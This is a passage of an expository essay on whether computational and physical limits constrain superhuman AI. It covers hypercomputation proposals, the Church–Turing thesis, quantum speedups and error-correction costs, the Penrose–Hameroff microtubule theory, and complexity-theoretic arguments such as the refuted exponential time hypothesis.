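In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a method that could tell whether any given equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can do this for every equation. The physicist Tien Kieu claims in *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* that a quantum device could do it in finite time.

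The device gives every possible whole-number solution its own quantum state, whose energy is the square of the difference between the equation's two sides. For x² = 7, the state for x = 2 has energy (4 − 7)² = 9, and the state for x = 3 has energy (9 − 7)² = 4. An equation has a whole-number solution exactly when the lowest energy is zero. Here the lowest is 4, so there is no such solution.

To find the lowest energy, the operator starts with a simpler system in its lowest-energy state and slowly changes it into the system for the equation. If the change is slow enough, the system very probably stays in its lowest-energy state, and a measurement at the end reveals the answer.

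This system needs infinitely many states, because there are infinitely many whole numbers to try. It is also unclear how slowly the process must run. If a program could always work out a sufficient time and a sufficient number of states, an ordinary computer could simulate the device, and Matiyasevich's theorem rules that out. To get around this, Kieu proposes a test that recognises the lowest state when it appears. He proves that the test works for systems with two states and argues that it extends to infinitely many, but in 2006 the mathematician Warren Smith published counterexamples to that extension.

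### Davis's objection

Martin Davis, who named the halting problem and whose work Matiyasevich built on, was a leading critic of hypercomputation. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006), he argued that programming such a machine requires something uncomputable to begin with. Siegelmann's network is the clearest example, because the digits of w already contain the answers. According to *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of his work, he thought the designs compute more than Turing machines only by dropping finiteness conditions that are essential to Turing's analysis.

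This objection applies less well to the black-hole computer, which would run an ordinary program on an ordinary kind of computer and wouldn't need to be given an uncomputable number. Its ability to compute infinitely much would come from the shape of spacetime and the endless supplies it would need.

The objection also doesn't prove that hypercomputers are impossible. A solar panel is useful even though it delivers only energy that the Sun has put in. Similarly, if nature contained an infinite resource that people could use, they could build a hypercomputer with it. Davis did not think anyone could completely rule this out.

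### What people can compute and what physics allows

Copeland and Shagrir explain that the original Church–Turing thesis is about what a person can work out by following rules. In 1936, Turing imagined a clerk with pencil and paper who can see only a limited number of symbols at once, changes one symbol at a time and has finitely many states of mind. He showed that a Turing machine can compute anything this clerk can. The argument relies on human limits, so it does not cover what a black hole or an electric circuit might do. Many people nevertheless think that it ruled out a machine that computes infinitely much.

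Copeland and Shagrir list three claims about physics that go by similar names:

- **Modest:** a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system can.
- **Bold:** a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system as accurately as anyone likes.
- **Super-bold:** a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of how any physical system behaves.

The modest version is the physical Church–Turing thesis as defined here, and a working hypercomputer would refute it. The super-bold version is easier to doubt. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf studied idealised materials made of an endless grid of atoms and proved that no program can tell, for every such material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. A Turing machine might still be able to simulate each material, just as it can run a program without knowing whether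 the program will ever stop, so the proof does not provide a design for a hypercomputer.

No theorem can establish the modest version, because a theorem only shows what follows from its axioms, and only observation can show which axioms describe the real world. Etesi and Németi's machine would be a counterexample if general relativity were the whole truth about physics, but not if Borsten and Kim are right about quantum effects. The thesis is like the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. A great deal of evidence supports that claim, but one working machine would refute it. Copeland and Shagrir say there is "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold version is false in the actual universe, but they think it is too early to say it is true.

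### Is the universe itself uncomputable?

In 2025 a group of physicists argued that reality goes beyond anything an algorithm can produce. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, reason as follows:

1. A complete theory of physics would be a formal system with finitely many axioms, from which computation generates space, time and everything in them.
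2. By Gödel's theorem, such a system has true statements that it cannot prove.
3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the detailed state of a black hole.
4. The theory therefore needs something non-algorithmic, a "truth predicate" that certifies facts no computation can reach.
5. A simulation is an algorithm, so the universe cannot be a simulation.

If they were right, nature would already contain an uncomputable ingredient, and the modest thesis might be false as well. Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that they confuse what a theory can prove with what a process can do. Redden's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. No program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. Yet any laptop can work out the next step of any finite pattern, because each cell's next state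 depends only on whether it is on now and how many of its eight neighbours are on.

The same could be true of the universe. Its laws might determine each moment from the one before by a simple calculation, even if no general method could answer some questions about its distant future. To show that no computer could simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would have to find a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an unsolvable problem. They cite results like the one about energy gaps, but those concern general questions about infinite families of systems.

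*Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) gives an example from quantum physics of a property that is decidable, meaning that some program gives the right answer, even though that answer cannot always be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

Redden's comment is weak where it cites the Church–Turing thesis as the reason nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically possible, because the dispute is about whether that thesis holds for physics. The comment's main objection does not depend on the thesis, and it is enough to refute the inference from "unprovable" to "uncomputable". Faizal and colleagues also appeal to Lucas and Penrose to argue that people can grasp truths beyond computation, so their case has the same problems as the Lucas–Penrose argument.

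### An AI with a halting oracle

Suppose someone did build a hypercomputer and connected it to an AI. In his doctoral thesis of the late 1930s, Turing called such a helper an oracle. This one takes the text of any ordinary program and immediately answers "stops" or "never stops". The AI would gain a great deal:

- **Conjectures.** It could settle any conjecture that a search for a counterexample would refute if the conjecture were false. Goldbach's conjecture would take one question. So would the Riemann hypothesis, for which Alpöge and Claude needed 17 million lines.
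- **Proofs.** The AI could ask about a program that searches for a proof of a given statement and stops when it finds one. If a proof exists, a few more questions reveal the length of the shortest one. The AI can then ask whether a proof of that length begins with a 0, and so on. A million-bit proof would take about a million questions, and an ordinary computer could check it.
- **Equations.** It could solve Hilbert's problem for any equation. Kieu argues in *Hypercomputability of quantum adiabatic processes* that a single mechanical procedure of this kind would settle many important conjectures.
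- **Searches.** It could find a password, or the best design by some calculable standard, one bit at a time, even where trying every possibility would take longer than the age of the universe.

The oracle would still be unable to settle some mathematical questions. One possible example is the conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. No single pair could refute it, and no search could confirm that the pairs had run out. The oracle could determine whether a proof exists in a given system, but there may be no proof there of either the conjecture or its negation. Etesi and Németi add a more general limit. Every design for a machine has a finite description, so all possible designs would fit on one endless numbered list. There are too many functions on whole numbers to fit on such a list, so there must be some that no machine of any kind computes.

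The AI would also know no more about the world than before. It could not use the oracle to find out whether a new drug is safe, because that depends on facts about human bodies that nobody has measured. It could use the oracle to search a model of the body for the most promising drug, but the result would be only as good as the model. Cell cultures would grow no faster, and weather forecasts would still fail after a few weeks. An AI with a perfect oracle could still be poor at biology or at dealing with people, and so fall short of being superhuman at nearly everything.

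A finite user could also never fully verify the oracle. Given enough time, she can confirm the answer "stops" by running the program, but running it can only ever disprove the answer "never stops". She may find a proof that the program never stops, but for some programs the standard axioms provide none. However many answers she confirms, an ordinary machine with those answers stored in a table would have passed the same tests. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests that the real issue is whether anyone could ever confirm that a physical system has such powers.

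Nobody has tested an ordinary calculator on every possible sum either, but people trust calculators because they understand how the circuits work. To trust the oracle in the same way, they would need to trust a physical theory about infinitely many steps or digits, even though every experiment supporting that theory would have tested only finitely many.

She would also use only a finite part of its power. If she asked one question a second for a hundred years, she would receive about 3.2 billion one-bit answers, or roughly 400 megabytes. If she chose her questions in advance, she would need only the number of those programs that stop, which fits in 32 bits. An ordinary computer with enough time and memory could then replace the oracle by running the programs side by side until that many had stopped, as with Legg's predictor. But she has no general way to find that number.

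## What quantum computers would add

Unlike halting oracles, quantum computers exist, and several companies have built them. Leaving aside designs like Kieu's, which needs infinitely many states, they can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't, but they could do some jobs faster or with less memory. The popular explanation that a quantum computer tries every possible answer at once is wrong. If it were right, a small quantum computer could quickly solve many intractable problems.

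### Why it can't just try everything

A quantum state has a weight for each possible measurement result, and the probability of each result is the square of its weight. Unlike probabilities, weights can be negative, so they can cancel out, an effect physicists call interference.

A single qubit is enough to show it. One common operation turns 0 into an equal mixture of 0 and 1, each with weight 1/√2. It turns 1 into a similar mixture, except that the weight of 1 is −1/√2. Suppose the qubit starts at 0 and goes through the operation twice. There are two routes to a final 1, with weights

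(1/√2 × 1/√2) + (1/√2 × −1/√2) = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

The amplitudes of the two routes to a final 0 add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the result is always 0. Flipping a coin twice leaves it as random as flipping it once, because ordinary probabilities can't cancel.

The state of n qubits has 2^n weights, one for each string of n bits. A programmer can give every string the same weight and run a check on all of them in a single operation. But a measurement then shows only one random string and its result, and the rest are lost, so this is no better than guessing a string and checking it. To do better, the programmer has to make the weights of the wrong answers cancel without knowing which answers are wrong, and people know how to do that efficiently only for certain problems.

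Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that n qubits can yield at most n readable bits. Describing the state of 300 qubits takes about 10^90 numbers, but nobody can read more than 300 bits from them. The weight of a single qubit could in principle have infinitely many digits, like the weights in Siegelmann's network, but measuring the qubit gives only one bit, so the bound also rules out this route to infinite computing.

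### Speedups that use structure

The most famous quantum speedup is for factoring large numbers. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that works by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the method divides successive powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half of four gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

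Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end, but the hard part is finding how often the pattern repeats. RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, uses 617-digit numbers, whose patterns are far too long to write out. Shor's method puts a huge range of powers into superposition and makes outcomes that don't fit the pattern cancel out. It is, loosely speaking, exponentially faster than the known methods for ordinary computers, though nobody has proved that no fast method exists for them.

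Quantum computers would probably be useful for simulating molecules. Describing n interacting two-state particles exactly can take 2^n numbers, so each extra particle can double the work for an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can represent the same particles with about n qubits. This could help an AI design drugs or materials. The AI itself could run on ordinary chips and send its chemistry problems to a quantum computer, as a human chemist would.

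### The square root of a very large number

For problems without such structure, the main tool is a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996. Suppose one of four boxes holds a prize. Grover's method starts with a weight of 1/2 on each box. It flips the sign of the prize box's weight, which gives 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. It then reflects every weight about the average, 1/4, so the weights of the three empty boxes go from 1/2 to 0 and the prize box's weight goes from −1/2 to 1. A measurement is then certain to find the prize after a single check, while opening the boxes one by one could take three.

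With N boxes, the weight of the right one starts at 1/√N and at first grows by about 2/√N a step. It gets close to 1 after about (π/4)√N steps. The table compares a quantum computer that takes a million Grover steps a second with a supercomputer that checks every option, making 10^18 checks a second.

| Options | Ordinary checks | Years | Grover steps | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 | 8.8 × 10^14 | 28 |
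| 2^200 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 5 × 10^34 | 1.0 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^16 |

The quantum computer cuts the search from 40,000 years to 28. But doubling the length of the string from 100 bits to 200 puts the search out of reach again, because the quantum computer would then need 3 × 10^16 years, about two million times the age of the universe. Splitting the search among a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster, whereas splitting it among a million ordinary computers makes it a million times faster.

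No quantum method can give more than a quadratic speedup for pure search. Aaronson, in *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)*, credits the proof to Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani. Other unstructured problems may allow somewhat more. Microsoft (2020) describes a theorem that the best possible speedup for them is a fourth power, counting only how often the computer looks at its input. If an ordinary computer must look 10^12 times, a quantum computer must look at least about 1,000 times.

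### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

These limits leave open whether a quantum computer could do exponentially better on typical inputs while failing on a few others. Aaronson and Ambainis argued in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2012) that it could not, provided that a certain conjecture about polynomials is true.

Suppose a quantum program looks at its input bits T times and then answers a yes-or-no question. The probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture is that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on its value. If so, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum program by repeatedly reading the most influential bit and substituting its value into the polynomial, until the remaining bits hardly matter. For most inputs, the number of bits it reads grows only as a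 power of T, so the quantum advantage is not exponential.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, obtained by running an internal version of Claude in its research system. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that other experts have gone through it and understood it. The proof shows that some bit has an influence of at least roughly 1/d^6, where d is the degree. For a program that looks ten times, d can be 20, and 20^6 is 64 million. The theorem therefore still allows speedups that are large but not exponential.

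One computer scientist announced that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead, but Aaronson rejects this. Shor's method is unaffected because its input has a regular pattern, which makes it far from random. Simulating molecules generally doesn't involve looking up input bits in this way. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that, even with random inputs, exponential speedups are possible for some problems that require finding a solution rather than answering yes or no.

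The theorem also doesn't directly settle what quantum computers could do for AI, because text, pictures and measurements have a great deal of structure, unlike random bits. For most of the work an AI does, nobody has shown that interference can exploit that structure.

### What error correction costs

All of this assumes perfect qubits. Real ones pick up errors from stray fields, heat and imperfect control. Engineers therefore encode one reliable "logical" qubit in several physical ones and repeatedly measure whether those agree, without measuring the encoded information.

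More physical qubits can correct more errors, but they also add more parts that can fail. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the rule that decides which effect wins. If each part fails with probability p, the logical error rate is proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2).

Here p_th is a threshold that depends on the error-correction method, and d, the code distance, measures the code's redundancy. Raising d lowers the logical qubit's error rate only if the physical error rate is below p_th, because above it the extra components introduce more errors than they help correct.

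Lavasani and colleagues tested this on Helios, a Quantinuum computer that uses electrically charged atoms as qubits. With 7, 19 and 37 physical qubits per logical qubit, they measured about 550, 38 and 5 logical errors per million rounds of correction. Each step up cut the errors by a factor of about 12. The last figure is rough because it comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, but the trend is clear.

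The result is for storing information, which is easier than computing with it. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports about 70 errors per million in a simple operation between two logical qubits. It also quotes a projection that 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion would take about 30,000 physical qubits, compared with the 98 that Helios has.

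Error correction also slows down every operation, which reduces the advantage of Grover's method. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes that a machine needs 10 microseconds to react to each round of measurements. If one Grover step takes 1,000 operations in sequence and each waits that long, the machine runs 100 steps a second instead of a million. The search through 2^100 options then takes 280,000 years, seven times longer than on the supercomputer. The quantum computer would be faster only on searches that take both machines more than about two million years.

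Experts have reached similar conclusions in several settings. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) finds poor prospects for square-root speedups, even under assumptions that favour the quantum computer, but much better prospects for fourth-power speedups. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that ordinary hardware is still faster and cheaper at the guessing that Bitcoin mining requires.

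The check can also take a lot of computation. *Grover Search for a Threshold-Fraction Variant of the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2026) describes a quantum search for one of the shortest routes through N cities. Its quantum check takes about N² times as much computation as an ordinary one. With 100 cities, the quantum method beats random sampling only if fewer than about one route in 100 million is good enough. A quantum memory that could look up distances directly would remove this extra computation, but it is hard to build.

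### The machines of late 2026

Shor's method has a large enough advantage to outweigh these overheads, so engineers use it to judge how large a useful quantum computer must be. A simple calculation in *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 4,096 logical qubits, each made of 729 physical qubits, or about three million physical qubits in all.

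Better designs need far fewer qubits. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, estimate that about 102,000 atoms held by laser light could break RSA-2048 in 97 days, and that 11,000 to 14,000 could do it, but much more slowly. All of them work for Oratomic, which has an interest in atomic qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, which is about superconducting circuits, estimates 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, but it assumes that one of the two main kinds of error never happens.

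Nobody has a machine like that yet. Cain and colleagues report that physicists have trapped arrays of 6,100 atomic qubits without computing on them, and have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500. Okdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits* reports IBM experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard" operations. The US Department of Energy aims for 100 logical qubits and 100,000 such operations by the end of 2028, but breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of these operations.

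Progress has been fast enough to change forecasts. Quantinuum (2026) expects to have a general-purpose, error-corrected machine by 2029. In November 2025, Aaronson called it a "live possibility" that an error-corrected computer would run Shor's method before the 2028 US presidential election.

### Quantum machine learning

AI mostly involves learning from large amounts of data, and the problem for quantum computers is loading that data. A language model can have a trillion weights. If a quantum computer loaded them one at a time, at 10 microseconds each, a single pass would take 116 days.

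Around 2010, researchers found quantum methods that seemed exponentially faster at the linear algebra behind machine learning. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) explains that these methods assume the data are already in superposition, and that putting them there can use up the time saved. Ewin Tang and others later found that ordinary computers also do much better when given similarly convenient access to the data. According to *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), this reduced the quantum advantage from exponential to polynomial for many tasks, although some of the polynomials are large.

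A more promising result concerns memory. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, designed a quantum computer that uses each piece of data to change its state slightly, then discards the data. It then extracts a small model that can, for example, sort film reviews into good and bad. They proved that an ordinary machine needs exponentially more memory to do the same job in general from the same stream of data. This doesn't break Holevo's bound, because the quantum computer keeps only what the task requires and cannot reproduce the data.

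In simulations with real film reviews and genetic data, fewer than 60 logical qubits matched ordinary methods that used ten thousand to a million times as much memory. Even a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, which fit easily on a phone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer that can store all the data takes about as long in theory, and may be faster in practice because its operations are quicker. The memory advantage would matter for streams of data too big to store, such as those from particle colliders. The researchers have not shown that a quantum computer could train a better language model.

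### Would superintelligence need a quantum leap?

In 2024 Grabowska and Gunia examined the hope that quantum computers will bring about a technological singularity, in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass people. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. Many writers expect superintelligence to come from growth in computing power, and ordinary computers are approaching their limits.
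2. For quantum computers to cause a singularity, they would apparently have to cross two barriers, by solving uncomputable problems and by solving intractable ones efficiently.
3. They can't cross the first barrier, because a Turing machine can simulate them.
4. They probably can't cross the second either, because they speed up only certain problems, and experts doubt that these include the hardest ones.
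5. So quantum computers will not deliver superintelligence in this way.

Steps 3 and 4 are sound, and they give good reason not to expect a quantum computer to make an AI exponentially smarter at everything. Step 2 is the weak point, because neither Bostrom's definition of superintelligence nor DeepMind's requires a machine to solve an uncomputable problem, or every intractable one. People do neither, so a machine can outperform them without doing either.

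The paper does not always distinguish the two barriers. It says that before Shor, nobody could factor whole numbers in finite time on any machine, but trying every possible divisor always finds the factors in finite time. It also uses "quantum supremacy" to mean crossing both barriers, while John Preskill, the physicist who coined the term, meant only doing something that ordinary computers can't do in practice.

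Grabowska and Gunia consider a second route, in which quantum computers speed up existing AI methods. Their best example is reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. A quantum computer can give a square-root speedup in choosing what to do next, but the program still has to try things in the world and wait for the results. In 2024 they also doubted that existing AI methods were close to general intelligence. That doubt looks much weaker now that AI systems running on ordinary chips have done the mathematics of 2026.

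They claim only that quantum computers seem to add little to the prospects of superintelligence, not that superintelligence is impossible. That may well be right, but it isn't evidence that finite computing is insufficient, because a superhuman AI wouldn't need quantum computers if ordinary ones are enough.

### Is the brain a quantum computer?

Quantum hardware would matter more if the brain relied on quantum effects, as Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have argued since the 1990s. Their theory concerns microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that give cells their shape and carry materials around inside them. They propose that the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions, which build up until gravity makes them collapse. In their view, each collapse is a moment of consciousness, and its outcome is something no Turing machine could compute.

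When a particle in superposition interacts with its surroundings, the interference soon disappears. Physicists call this decoherence. Quantum computers delay it with vacuum chambers, extreme cold or both, whereas a brain is warm and full of moving ions.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would lose it in about 10^-20 seconds, mainly because of collisions with ions and water molecules. For a superposition in a microtubule, he estimated about 10^-13 seconds. Thinking happens over thousandths to tenths of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer than either estimate.

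Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model, one in which superpositions spread over much larger distances than the theory requires. With their corrections, his formula gave superpositions lasting 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. That was far longer than his estimate, but still at least 250 times too short, because the theory at that time linked conscious moments to brain rhythms of about 40 a second, or one every 25 milliseconds. They suggested that ordered water around the tubes and energy from the cell might protect the superpositions for longer. In 2014, Penrose and Hameroff proposed that very fast vibrations might combine to produce the slower rhythms.

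Two experiments published in 2024 revived interest in the theory. In one of them, Philip Kurian and colleagues found signs of superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together, in microtubules. The result shows that a quantum effect can survive at room temperature in these structures, but not that neurons use it or that superpositions last long enough to compute anything.

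In the other experiment, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then an anaesthetic gas. The rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness than they did without the drug. This fits the idea that anaesthetics act on microtubules, which the theory predicts. But microtubules also have ordinary functions in every neuron, and disturbing those could change how a brain responds to an anaesthetic without any quantum computing. No experiment seems to have shown a brain using a superposition to compute something.

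People are also bad at the tasks that suit quantum computers, such as factoring large numbers. Grabowska and Gunia, following Aaronson, note that we might expect someone with a quantum computer in her head to do this easily.

Even if the brain is a quantum computer, it is finite, so a Turing machine could simulate it, though perhaps exponentially slowly. A large enough quantum computer could simulate it efficiently. Engineers might need far more qubits than anyone now plans to build, but they wouldn't need infinite computing. Only Penrose's further claim, that the collapse of the quantum state is uncomputable, would rule out simulation on either kind of computer. His main reason for it is the argument from Gödel's theorem. Even if he is right, the brain uses this physics in 1.5 kg of ordinary matter, and nothing in his theory prevents engineers from building a device that does the same.

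## Whether hard problems put superhuman AI out of reach

Hard problems limit every computer, quantum or not, and some writers think they would keep any machine close to the human level. The essayist Gwern Branwen rejects this view but sets out a careful version of the argument for it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Shortened, it runs as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces, such as planning, proving theorems and training neural networks, belong to classes of problems whose difficulty rises very steeply with size.
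2. Any agent can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve problems only slightly larger than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly greater rewards, which have small effects even in the long run.
5. So the arrival of AI smarter than people would change little.

The argument doesn't depend on uncomputable functions or undiscovered physics. It also remains strong if we spend more on chips, because the computation that hard problems require grows exponentially and quickly exceeds the added capacity.

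### What more computing buys

Suppose a task consists of n yes-or-no choices, and the only method is to try every combination. There are 2^n of them. A machine that checks 10^18 combinations a second gets through about 3 × 10^25 in a year, which is enough for about 85 choices. Now give it 10^23 times as much computing. The number of extra choices it can handle is

log₂(10^23) = 23 × log₂(10) ≈ 76.

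The new machine can handle about 161 choices, so a hundred billion trillion times more computing less than doubles the size of problem that can be solved. Grover's quantum search would at best roughly double that size. If a method's running time grew only as the cube of the problem's size, the same increase in computing would allow problems 46 million times larger.

Computer scientists use the class P to draw the line between these cases. It contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether the two classes are the same, a question called the P versus NP problem.

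In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. But no known method finds such a group much faster than trying every group of 300. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including tens of thousands in scheduling, routing and design.

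Fortnow believes that P and NP are different and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. He also warns that the answer may not determine what computers can do in practice. Even if P equals NP, the method for solving NP problems could be too slow for anyone to use, and if they differ, ordinary software may still work well on the problems people care about.

### When nobody has to try everything

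A huge number of combinations does not by itself make a problem hard. Suppose a traveller passes through 100 regions in order and stops in one of two towns in each. She has 2^100 possible routes, or about 10^30. If the fare for each leg depends only on the two towns it joins, she can find the cheapest route with about 400 additions. She works out the cheapest way to reach each town in the second region, then uses those two results to do the same for the third, and so on. She can forget the other routes to each town because the onward fares are the same however she got there.

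Other problems allow less tidy shortcuts. If the first ten choices break a rule, a program can skip every combination that begins with them. It can also skip a whole family of solutions if it proves that they must all be worse than one it already has.

In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, researchers can find an excellent route long before they can prove that none is shorter. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. The number of possible tours has about 99,000 digits. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter than his 855,597. Proving that his tour was the shortest took until May 2004, fourteen months after he found it, and used the equivalent of 85 years on one computer.

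Exhaustive search is hard to avoid when a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right one. Good encryption keys have this property because their designers worked to achieve it. Many problems fall between finding an encryption key and finding the cheapest route, and nobody knows how much searching they require.

### The hypothesis that fell

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which many researchers then used to estimate how hard other problems are. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of answers to yes-or-no questions satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition has three parts, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays at home". The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for n questions. The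 best known methods took about 1.31^n steps, which is 2^(0.39n).

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a disproof by one of their AI models. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's method decides whether such a formula has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in about

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

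steps, where C is a constant. The company also released a Lean proof, with a slightly weaker bound. Since √(log n) outgrows log log n, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

"Eventually" is a very long way off because the networks in Anthropic's method grow so quickly. The method turns the formula into a network and works on it in levels. Each level squares the number of nodes, which doubles its logarithm, and divides the exponent, relative to the size of the network, by about √2. Halving the relative exponent therefore takes two levels, which raise the number of nodes to its fourth power. A network of a million nodes would have to grow to 10^24 nodes.

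In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Ruhollah Majdoddin (2026) worked out how large a formula must be before the new bound beats the best older methods. Even with his improvements to the method, the threshold for counting solutions is about 2^420 conditions, or 10^126, when there are as many conditions as variables. For 3-SAT in general, he estimated a threshold of 2^8,600,000,000 variables. He also proved, using a simplified cost model, that no method in a broad family built on the same plan can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. All these numbers far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever write down a formula that large.

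The result also leaves many hard problems no easier to solve. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists some that do become easier in theory, such as finding the smallest set of junctions that includes at least one end of every road. But Computational Complexity notes that the travelling salesman problem does not, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

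An older, weaker hypothesis, from 1990, has not been refuted. It rules out methods that take 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the results that relied on the refuted hypothesis follow from this one with slightly smaller exponents.

The refutation has had no practical effect yet, and Impagliazzo expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people", he said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The machine's discovery of a faster method matters more as a warning that people may know less than they think about which problems are hard. Most claims that a problem is hard are conjectures, based on the failure of clever people to find a fast method.

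Attempts to prove such claims have a poor record. One journal article claimed to show that satisfiability problems require nearly exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025) objected in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article made an unwarranted assumption about every possible algorithm. Williams had also publicly doubted the exponential time hypothesis for years.

Still, one refuted conjecture is weak evidence that the others are false. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 97% before the refutation and 95% after it. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had considered a warm-up since the 1970s. It seems sensible to assume that the hardest problems really are hard and ask whether superhuman AI would have to solve them.

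### Is learning to act like a person intractable?

The hard problem may be building the AI in the first place. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method she likes and has error-free examples of what people do. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a kind of computation, so the right program may exist, but their theorem is about how long it takes to find it.

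The formal problem has these parts:

- A situation is a string of n bits. In each situation, some of the possible behaviours count as human-like.
- A probability distribution D produces examples, each of which pairs a situation with a human-like behaviour.
- The learner can draw examples from D and must output a program of at most K bits.
- In new situations from D, that program must choose human-like behaviour more often than random choice would, by a margin that is not vanishingly small.

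This requirement is weak, since a program only slightly better than chance would meet it. The theorem is that no learner can meet it in polynomial time for every D where it can be met, unless randomised programs can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Hardly any experts believe they can.

The proof relies on a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. He considered a stream of examples, each labelled 0 or 1, where either some short program predicts every label correctly or no program of about that length does noticeably better than flipping a coin. Hirahara showed that telling these two cases apart is as hard as any problem in NP. A fast learner would make this quick, because someone could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. The program would beat chance exactly when the labels followed a short rule.

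Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. It requires the learner to succeed on every D, including the artificial ones from Hirahara's construction, in which the rule is extremely hard to detect. Human behaviour produces particular distributions, and nobody has shown that these are among the hard ones. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a precise definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for every real learning system's bias towards some kinds of pattern.

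His objection looks decisive. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would show that no program can feasibly learn to tell cats from dogs. The theorem's low bar is also a problem for it. A language model guessing at random among 50,000 options for the next piece of text would be right once in 50,000 tries, and real models do far better.

Defenders of van Rooij's argument could answer that the theorem is about how difficulty grows, so success on small cases doesn't rule out failure on large ones. That's true, but then the theorem doesn't show where failure begins, and that point could be far above the human level.

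### Electrons and proteins

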